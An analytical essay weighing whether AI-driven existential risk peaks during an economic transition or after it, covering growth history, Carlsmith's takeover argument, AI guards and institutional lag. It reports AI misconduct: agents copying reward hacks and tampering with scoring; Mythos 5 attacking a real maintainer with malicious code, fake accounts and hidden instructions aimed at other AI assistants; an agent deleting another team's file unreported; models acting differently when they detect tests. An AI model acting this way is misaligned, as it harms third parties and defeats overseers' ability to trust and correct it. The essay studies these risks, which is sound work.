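| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks odd because the world economy actually doubles about every 15 years and industry is much older than 2020. These figures result from the way Hanson combines the eras. If x is output from the old way of producing things and y is output from the new one, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is large, the total follows whichever is bigger, so growth speeds up abruptly as the new way overtakes the old. When a is close to zero, the two blend for a long time. The best fit for a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers competed with hunters for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry. In this model, the industrial transition was only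 half complete in 2020.

Hanson also tried adding the eras together. That version needs a fourth, in-between era, which starts to dominate in 1730 and has a doubling time of 58 years. In this version, industry has a doubling time of 15 years and becomes dominant in 1903. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, but their dates for when industry became dominant differ by more than a century.

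In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson says that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, each less time than the economy took to double in the era before. If the next switch brought a similar speed-up, his preferred model suggests the economy would double about every two weeks.

This account relies on very little data. Hanson's figures for output before 10,000 BC come from just two population estimates. Economic historians also estimated much of the later series from population, because nobody recorded output. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, one growth modeller conceded that, with data this bad, complex mathematics may add little to verbal debate. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, instead describes growth that has sped up as the economy has got bigger, without separate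 eras. If that is right, the "transitions" are just stretches of one long acceleration, and it is harder to separate what happened during them from what happened afterwards.

### Did danger peak during the transitions or after them?

Neither transition ended in an existential catastrophe, so the evidence concerns lesser harms. Most of the evidence on farming suggests a lasting decline rather than a temporary crisis. In *WEEK 2*, notes for a graduate course in economic history, DeLong (2026) writes that people who took up farming became shorter, sicker and more unequal. Better technology produced more people instead of better lives until about 1500, which by Hanson's dates was more than 6,000 years after farming began to dominate.

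War seems to have followed a similar course. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, from a book on the economics of prehistory, argues that farming raised population density, that crowding at the best sites split people into elites and commoners, and that this division laid the foundations for chronic warfare. On that account, chronic war came from the society that farming created, and the transition to farming was only the start. The great epidemics came later still, with the Black Death in 1347 and the arrival of Old World diseases in the Americas after 1492. Both spread along trade and travel routes that took thousands of years to develop. But nobody has good figures for how often hunters fought or fell ill, so it is hard to say how much worse things became, or when they were worst.

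Farming made the typical life worse but probably reduced existential risk. The human population rose from about 4 million hunters to 200 million farmers, and a large, widespread population is harder to wipe out. Those who kept hunting lost most permanently, since farmers soon made up most of the world's population. We don't call the transition a catastrophe, partly because we descend mostly from the farmers, but a hunter who cared about that way of life might reasonably have done so.

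The gravest danger of industrialisation, nuclear weapons, appeared in 1945, some two centuries after industrialisation began. Whether they came after the transition to an industrial economy depends on when that transition ended. If industry became dominant in 1903, the bomb came 42 years after the transition. If the old and new ways of producing drew level only in 2020, the bomb came in the middle of it. World growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, which suggests that the transition ended at about the time nuclear weapons arrived. The industrial case therefore shows that the danger came late and outlasted the events that produced it, because countries kept the weapons, but it does not show that the danger came after the transition.

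The length of the delay may also be misleading. The world economy doubled perhaps four or five times between 1730 and 1945. If invention depends more on economic growth than on elapsed time, then in an economy that doubled every year, the new way of producing things would lead to its worst weapon in four or five years, quite possibly before the transition was over. With Hanson's doubling time of two weeks, it would take about two months.

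Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, draws the more comforting lesson that societies eventually brought every past upheaval under control through new rules and institutions, including nuclear weapons through deterrence and treaties. This is reasonable for factory conditions and the printing press, but premature for nuclear weapons. Even if the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1% or 2%, the world could, with some luck, have gone 81 years without one.

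### Other precedents for advanced AI

Freitas-Groff looks beyond economic history for comparisons. The method is to find sets of past events to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong, known as reference classes, and ask how often events of each kind ended badly. These are the figures meant to serve as starting points for the risk of human extinction within fifty years of such AI:

| Reference class | Weighted average | Range |
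| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinctions of other species after a more capable species arrives | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed to threaten extinction | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of more capable species. About half of the world's species of very large animals died out after humans reached them. But humans may be unusual. There are eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average extinction rate per great ape species is about 6%. Averaged over some 450 primate species, it is 0.1%. Which rate is relevant depends on whether superhuman AI would be like humans in particular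 or like clever animals in general. Freitas-Groff does not settle this, and biological evidence probably can't. The comparison may also mislead because people can design AI, whereas the animals that died out had no control over how humans evolved.

The figure for inventions comes from a formula. If n kinds of invention seemed to threaten extinction and none caused it, the estimated chance that the next one will is 1/(2 + 2n), so nine kinds give 1 in 20. Freitas-Groff treats this result as something like an upper limit, because the formula starts from a 50% chance of extinction and lowers it based only on the number of earlier inventions. The data on AI systems so far are even weaker, because they include too few deaths to support any extrapolation to the deaths of eight billion people.

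Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. The expected share of today's human resources that AI would control is much higher, with averages of 16% to 26%. The existential risk should lie between the two, since people could lose their future without going extinct. But control of resources is a poor measure of catastrophe, because machines would by definition manage most resources in a machine-run economy, and that could be fine if they managed them as people wished.

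For a comparison of periods, the timing of the risk matters as much as its size. The figures based on species put the risk at 1.6% in the first ten years and 6.7% in the first fifty, so most of it would fall after a ten-year transition. The figures based on inventions are 3.6% and 3.9%, so nearly all of the risk would fall within such a transition. Neither pattern is much evidence about timing. Half of the weight in the species figures goes to the assumption that AI would cause extinctions no faster than a biological species, which implies almost no risk in the first decade. The invention figures barely change because nearly all the inventions more than ten years old are also more than fifty years old. These reference classes give some reason to take the danger from AI seriously, but almost no reason to place it in a particular period.

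### What two transitions can show about a third

Surviving two transitions is weak evidence that transitions are safe. Freitas-Groff's formula, with two in place of nine, gives a 1 in 6 chance that the next one causes extinction. If the transitions to farming and industry had each carried a 68% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 10% chance of surviving both, so the one-in-ten test can't rule out any risk below 68%.

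Nobody thinks the switch to farming was anywhere near that dangerous, mainly because early farmers had no means of killing everyone and lived in scattered groups, so no single disaster was likely to reach them all. These reasons don't apply to a transition that starts with nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and a single connected economy.

History is more useful as evidence against the assumption that danger must be greatest while an economy is changing. Disease and war persisted in farming societies for thousands of years after people took up farming, and nuclear weapons still exist eighty years after their invention. This should make us less confident that a machine-run economy would become safe once it was established. But in the transitions to farming and industry, people kept making the decisions, however badly, and could keep correcting their mistakes for centuries. If people lose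 that ability during the next transition, the danger could be greatest then, and neither earlier transition offers a precedent.

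## Does handing decisions to machines create a danger that comes only once?

The strongest reason to think risk peaks during the transition is that people may hand control to machines once and never get it back. Companies would build capable machines that pursue goals, some of which would turn out to be wrong. The machines might then gain so much power that nobody could correct the mistake.

### The takeover argument

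The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in six premises. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to work out what they would gain from more computing power, or from stopping people switching them off. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The premises all concern the world by 2070:

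1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. They need not be better than people at everything, only at some of the tasks that bring power.
2. People have strong incentives to build them. A general demand for automation is not enough, because simpler systems might meet it. Strategic planning has to make machines more useful or cheaper to develop, or else emerge in sophisticated machines whether or not anyone wants it.
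3. APS systems that would not seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use. The faults must therefore be ones that testing misses or that companies will tolerate.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. For this to happen, they have to meet situations that bring out their faults.
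5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Every attempt to contain or reverse it has to fail.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. This is a judgement of value, since the future the machines would make has to be worth far less than the one people could have had.

Each premise is given a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the conclusion is the six probabilities multiplied together. Someone who gave each premise 80% would end up at 26%. Carlsmith estimated about 5%, and later raised this to more than 10%.

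The fifth premise would be hard to believe of most technologies. As Carlsmith points out, nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. A machine that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith has in mind a misaligned machine, which is more like an employee who steals from the company than a trading system that loses money through incompetence, for example by misjudging a share price.

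### When the danger would end

Carlsmith chose 2070 because many readers or their children should live to see whether the argument was right. None of the six premises implies that the danger ends with the transition. Comparing the periods therefore requires a further premise that this danger exists only during the transition, because afterwards people will either have lost control or have secured it.

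Because the comparison assumes an intact civilisation at the start of each period, a world in which people have already lost control does not count towards the later risk. The assumption that people who still have control at the end of the transition will keep it needs defending. They might have control because they have learned to align machines of any ability. They might also have it because the situation that would trigger a fault in the machines has not yet arisen, or because faulty machines tried to take over too early and failed. In either of the last two cases, the next generation of machines would put their control at risk again.

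Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that five generations of AI systems arrive during the transition and fifty more arrive after it, and that each brings its own chance of a takeover:

| Chance of takeover in each generation | First five generations | Next fifty generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 2% | 9.6% | 64% |
| 5% at first, then halving each time | 9.4% | 0.3% |
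| 5% divided by the generation's number (5%, 2.5%, 1.7% and so on) | 11.0% | 10.9% |

In the first row, developers must align each generation from scratch and never get better at it. The danger is then in effect a state risk, which grows as long as new generations keep arriving, and most of it comes after the transition. In the second row, developers learn so quickly that the danger is close to a step risk. In the third row, each generation is safer than the one before, but the fifty later generations together carry about as much risk as the first five. If new generations never stopped, a takeover would eventually become almost certain, but only after an extremely long time.

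The danger therefore belongs mainly to the transition only if the risk per generation falls fast or people stop building new generations, so showing that alignment will get easier is not enough.

### Can aligned machines guard against misaligned ones?

The risk might fall fast if the first aligned machines helped to keep later ones in check. They could test new systems, monitor them in use and do much of the research on aligning them. Carlsmith expects other kinds of AI system may help to manage the risk from APS systems. Human society already works partly like this. The researcher Katja Grace (2022) observes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that even particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interests. Grace suspects that self-interest would restrain more capable creatures less well. But a new machine surrounded by thousands of equally capable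 machines would be in much the same position as a criminal among other people.

An automated economy could also help a misaligned system, which Carlsmith notes may find it easier to use infrastructure that runs without people. The guards could have the same fault as the system they guard against, especially if one company trained both. And guards that reliably obeyed their owners would not stop those owners from seizing power, which is a separate danger.

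Some direct evidence suggests that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) do not reliably keep each other honest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could cheat by submitting work that passed an automatic check without doing the task properly. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

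These results are evidence against the simplest hope, that a well-behaved majority will keep a few bad systems in line. They are weaker evidence against dedicated guards, which would have a different task from the machines they watched and would gain nothing by copying them. The misbehavior in these results, passing a check dishonestly, is also far less serious than taking over the world.

If guards do work, they turn much of the state risk into a step risk that falls in the transition, because the first guards have to be aligned before there are any trustworthy machines to check them. Later guards would have help from earlier ones, though each replacement would still carry some risk. So misalignment probably creates a step risk when people first rely on machines they cannot check unaided. It probably also creates a state risk that lasts for as long as anyone builds new machines, and nobody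 knows which of the two risks is larger.

### A firm that comes to pursue its own goals

The discussion so far has assumed that a takeover would be an identifiable event. There is no such event in Christiano's example of a PepsiCo run by machines, which pursues profit whether or not any human cares about the result. Such a firm might work like the one in Carlsmith's report, which replaces its chief executive with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks each plan into tasks. Together the systems pursue profit within the law, although no single one has that goal.

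Suppose that the third system is slightly too lenient. Among thousands of proposed plans, those that exploit its leniency will tend to have the highest projected earnings, so the company will choose them more often than it would by chance. Profits rise, the owners see no reason to interfere, and competitors copy the arrangement.

For a long time, owners could replace the systems that manage a company, and courts could punish the company. The point of no return would come only when machines had enough influence over owners, courts and lawmakers to prevent both, which could be well after machines had taken over nearly all the work. New firms with new systems would also keep appearing, and each could go wrong in its own way. Much of the danger therefore looks like a state risk and could fall in the later period. The danger would fall mainly in the transition if most large companies handed their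 management to similar systems within a few years, because the companies would share the same faults before anyone had much experience of them.

### Objections to the premises

Garfinkel has challenged the second premise by questioning whether an automated economy needs APS systems at all. Carlsmith credits an unpublished document by Garfinkel for several of the reasons for doubt. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need strategic planning. Specialised machines, like specialised factory workers, may need less of it than general ones. And if strategic machines are dangerous, buyers have a reason to choose something else.

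Carlsmith replies that many of the things people most want done, such as running a company or winning a military campaign, consist largely of planning in a complicated world. Avoiding systems that plan would reduce the risk but also give up much of what AI could do. Garfinkel's example of an automated chief executive also shows that a system can plan strategically even if its parts do not. Events since 2021 favour Carlsmith. Vaid writes that agents working together are pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance, though many may still fall short of Carlsmith's definition.

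Garfinkel and others also noticed that the case for worrying about AI had changed over the years. Earlier versions often relied on one system suddenly becoming far more capable than everything else, and later ones did not. Keeping a conclusion while changing the reasons for it is some ground for suspicion. Carlsmith replies that the main idea has stayed the same, which is that advanced agents would be very powerful and might have reason to disempower people if their objectives were bad. He does not regard a sudden jump as essential. That is a fair defence of the risk, but the change affects when the danger would come. A sudden jump would put nearly all of it into a short period, whereas the version without one could apply to any decade in which people build powerful agents.

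Grace disputes several parts of the argument. The classic version assumes that a machine with a goal will take any opportunity to advance it, and so has a reason to control everything. Grace replies that machines can pursue goals less single-mindedly. An AI might manage Walmart's strategy much as a human manager would, without ever considering taking over the world to benefit Walmart. Buyers may even prefer such machines, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

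This is a good objection to arguments about perfectly consistent maximisers, but Carlsmith's argument requires only machines that seek power in some of the situations they meet. Grace also grants that humans, though far from perfectly consistent, are already consistent enough to be alarming.

Grace's second objection is to the third premise. People disagree about values too, so a machine's values may not have to match ours exactly for the future to go well, and machines may learn values quite accurately. Earlier writers argued that leaving one thing out of a list of human values could ruin the future. Grace compares this to claiming that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from many photographs almost never do. Grace grants one serious exception, which is a machine that understands its situation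 and pretends to share our values until it is free to act on its own. Accurate learning also guarantees only that a machine represents human values accurately, not that it acts on them.

Finally, a machine whose goals concern only the near future has little reason to accumulate power. Someone who wants above all to win a timed chess game should not spend the game raising money for chess lessons. Grace anticipates the reply that people may deliberately train machines to have long-term goals, since companies and governments want things that take decades. If they can get those things from machines that work on one short task at a time, the risk of a permanent takeover should be lower.

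### What has been learned since 2019

When AI Impacts interviewed relatively optimistic researchers in 2019 and 2020, several expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work. They thought faults would show up first in weaker systems, and companies would fix them because faulty products are less useful. The systems of that time could do so little on their own that nobody could test this prediction properly.

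The faults have shown up early. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of what models can do. The most serious case UK AISI has reported came in July 2026, when models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

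In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was a reasonable mistake. In long tasks, a model periodically continues from a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model carry on, with a simulator in place of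 the internet, or asked it directly about the situation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's justifications were often poor, and the clearly invalid ones all favoured continuing. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human who used such an assistant could have the same file. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favours finishing the task, but they lacked the training data to confirm it.

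The incident bears on both of Grace's main objections. Mythos 5 showed no sign of seeking to control the world, but it found a route to its goal that nobody had offered it, which Grace hoped many commercially useful machines would not do. It had also learned what people object to well enough to answer correctly when asked, but it took that route anyway. Most of the other models in the experiment also acted against their own answers at least some of the time.

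### Does each generation have to be aligned afresh?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a target that the model was allowed to attack. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
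| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

OpenAI's rate rose with each more capable model. Anthropic's rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and was far lower in later models. The increases suggest that good conduct in one generation does not automatically carry over to the next, as it would if the danger were a pure step risk. The fall after Mythos 5 is what the optimists of 2019 expected. A fault appeared before it could do lasting damage, and later models showed much less of it.

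Both trends are less clear than they look. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the reasons it gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, and the model might behave differently if it took them to be real. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

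One precondition of the takeover argument, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), is that some systems would know whether they were in training or in use. A quick experiment by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that this kind of awareness now affects how models behave. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative.

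### Cheating rates and the probability of takeover

The hacking challenges are unusual because they ask a model to break into something, so ordinary work gives a broader picture. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on everyday tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scoring or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

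OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct, which is a reason to take cheating seriously.

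The low rates show that developers can make cheating rare on tasks like these, and the high rates show that some companies release models that cheat on more than half of them. But the rates depend on the test. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% on peralice's benchmark, while the two models cheated at the same rate on Gray Swan's test.

Even an accurate rate of misconduct would not give the probability of a takeover, because an attempt also has to succeed. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as serious (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That is one case in about 120 million records. If a machine-run economy carried out a hypothetical trillion similar tasks a year, the same rate would produce about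 8,300 such cases.

If one such case in a billion led to a takeover, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 120,000. If one in a million did, it would be about 0.8%, and the risk over a century would be more than half. No test so far measures the chance that a case leads to a takeover, because it depends on how capable future machines are, what defences they face and whether other machines help or stop them. These estimates also treat the cases as independent. Copies of the same model share its faults, so thousands of them could fail together, and past cases involving one agent at a time are little evidence of how likely that is.

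## Can institutions and defences keep up with faster change?

The transition could be dangerous even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. Machines that do research would invent new weapons along with new medicines, and their owners could gain a great deal of power, while elections, courts and treaties moved no faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this argument most fully in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade.

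They think fast progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, but they do not argue that it is worse than slow progress overall. Speed raises the total risk only if it makes the dangers harder to handle, because squeezing the same dangers into less time does not raise the total by itself.

### How large the speed-up might be

The estimate starts from research effort, the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. As of early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and models of a given ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year. Together, these trends would let developers multiply the number of equally capable AI researchers they run by 25 each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. This growth adds little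 to total research effort while AI does little of the research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows at close to the AI rate.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones and people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century's progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort, which means nearly doubling it every year. In their pessimistic scenario, training runs stop getting bigger once AI matches human researchers, other trends slow down, and AI never sets off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade, which in their model produces more than three hundred years of progress.

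Research also needs experiments, laboratories and factories, which thinking alone can't replace. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, still only a thousandth of their pessimistic projection. The size of that allowance is a guess. They add that slow fields need not hold back the average, because mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly while drug development lagged. This makes their estimate more plausible but less useful for judging danger, since a century's worth of progress mostly in mathematics and software would not bring a century's worth of new weapons.

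### A century of events in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

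If everything sped up equally, including people, events would happen faster but turn out the same. Problems arise when people and institutions don't speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that technology advanced as it really did, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some institutions have fixed timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice.

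The Cuban example probably overstates the problem within a crisis, because faster invention would not by itself have shortened Kennedy's thirteen days. It would, however, have brought crises closer together, leaving less time to learn from each one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the crisis. At ten times the pace of invention, a decade's worth of new weapons could have arrived in that year.

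MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges goes well beyond weapons. Courts would have to decide who is liable when an AI agent causes harm, and whether AI systems have rights. If each copy of a system had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would win elections. Countries would need rules about who owns resources in space, and early claims might be almost impossible to reverse. Mistakes on these questions could destroy much of the future's value without killing anyone, but the clearest routes to catastrophe are new weapons, war and the seizure of power.

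### Weapons that arrive before the defence

An engineered virus could spread faster than natural ones, resist treatment and lie dormant while it crossed the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that without very substantial preparation, a single release could kill most people. They suggest fairly ordinary defences: ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems for spotting new pathogens early. But somebody has to make and pay for all of this and install the lamps in a great many buildings, while an attacker needs only one release and can skip the safety trials that a vaccine must pass.

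Drones may favour attackers too. One deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and a swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. Nuclear weapons could become more dangerous if countries built many more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, though the National Academies' committee was less confident of this. But an industrial base a thousand times larger could build a thousand times as many warheads, and a war fought with them would be much more likely to end humanity.

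These problems also exist outside the transition. The world has lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years without a dependable defence against them. The gap between attack and defence would matter most during the transition if invention were fastest then, or if a few general defences, such as clean indoor air, eventually worked against almost any pathogen. It would persist afterwards if machines kept inventing new weapons, or if some weapons had no good defence. Arsenals might peak after the transition, since much of the industrial growth that could pay for them would come late.

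A common reply is that AI speeds up defence as well as attack, and a recent software case offers a test. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first flaw with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious and thought knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

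According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older software. The security team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. Fixing it became the top priority, and the patch came out 71 days later. The slowest step had been a human decision, and AI helped end the delay by showing that the danger was real.

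In the last two days before the release, rumours spread online, Calif mistakenly published a video of a working attack, and, according to the Foundation, another security company released the fix early, which let attackers study it. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Some attackers may not have needed the leak, since Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's finding of an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch.

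Yet the feared wave of break-ins had not come by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries but no widespread success. One researcher recorded 35 working attacks, all on decoy servers whose set-up favoured the attacker. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, called the mass hacks "largely averted", and in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. But Greig cites an estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

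Defenders did well here, and AI helped them. But software is unusually easy to defend, because developers can copy a patch to millions of servers for almost nothing, whereas ultraviolet lamps must be installed one building at a time. Even in software, people limited the pace. Between July and October, PHP's security team worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

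The case is very weak evidence about existential risk. Stolen data and broken websites would have been expensive, but people could have recovered from them. And a single success rules out only failure rates above 90%, by the one-in-ten test used earlier for natural extinction.

### Striking first and racing ahead

A new technology can make war more likely before anyone has finished building it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side could still retaliate after a surprise attack. If one country is about to complete an effective missile defence, it will soon be able to attack without fear of retaliation. Its rival may therefore strike while its own missiles can still get through, even if neither country wants a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to "Thucydides' Trap", the idea that a leading power may fight a rising one while it still has the advantage. They suggest this could happen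 if China began clearly overtaking the United States, or the reverse.

Fast growth makes these pressures worse because it turns small leads into large ones. If two countries follow the same growth path a year apart, the leader's economy is 7% larger when economies double every ten years, twice as large when they double every year, and 16 times as large when they double every three months. A year's delay that hardly mattered before could then decide a war. Countries would have a reason to cut safety testing to get ahead, and more careful rivals would feel pressure to do the same.

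The arithmetic assumes that the follower can't catch up by copying, but followers have often been able to. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The United States didn't use its monopoly to start a preventive war, but that is only one case, and the country had far too few bombs at the time to win such a war quickly.

The risk of war caused by shifting power is more plausibly concentrated in the transition than the risk from new weapons, because the balance of power would probably shift fastest then. The risk of such a war would fall if growth slowed, or if one country or alliance became too strong to challenge, but it could rise again later. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country to build large industries in space could come to dominate all the others without fighting, perhaps long after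 machines had taken over the work on Earth. Its rivals might foresee this and try to stop it by force.

AI could also help countries avoid war. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine machine negotiators that see both sides' secrets, work out a deal and then delete everything except the agreed terms. Other systems could check that countries were keeping their promises without exposing unrelated secrets. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite evidence that richer societies fight less and spend more on safety. These are good reasons to hope that a rich, machine-run world would eventually be peaceful, but they are less reassuring about the transition, when governments would have to trust new systems with their survival. The same technology could also let a country commit itself irrevocably to retaliating, whatever the consequences.

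### Seizing power with obedient machines

Every dictator so far has needed other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can stall, and allies can change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that automated armies and bureaucracies, loyal to one person, would remove this check. That person might be a president who refuses to leave office, or an executive whose engineers hid instructions in systems the army bought. A company at the technological frontier might even build its own army if its factories could double their output every few months.

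Such a regime could also last far longer than past ones. Human supporters grow old and change their minds, but a regime could copy its machine supporters unchanged. AI surveillance could find dissenters before they organised. At worst, the regime could become a permanent dictatorship, which would be an existential catastrophe.

A coup may be most tempting during the transition, when armies have bought the machines but parliaments and courts have not yet settled who may command them. Good rules, and machines that refused unlawful orders, would make later attempts harder. But every later government would still have an automated army, and someone might always find a way around the rules. The danger is partly a state risk that continues after the transition.

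Before the transition, every ruler needs human helpers, so the danger of such a coup is much smaller. This is a good reason to think that both later periods are riskier than the first in this respect, but it is little help in judging which of the two is worse.

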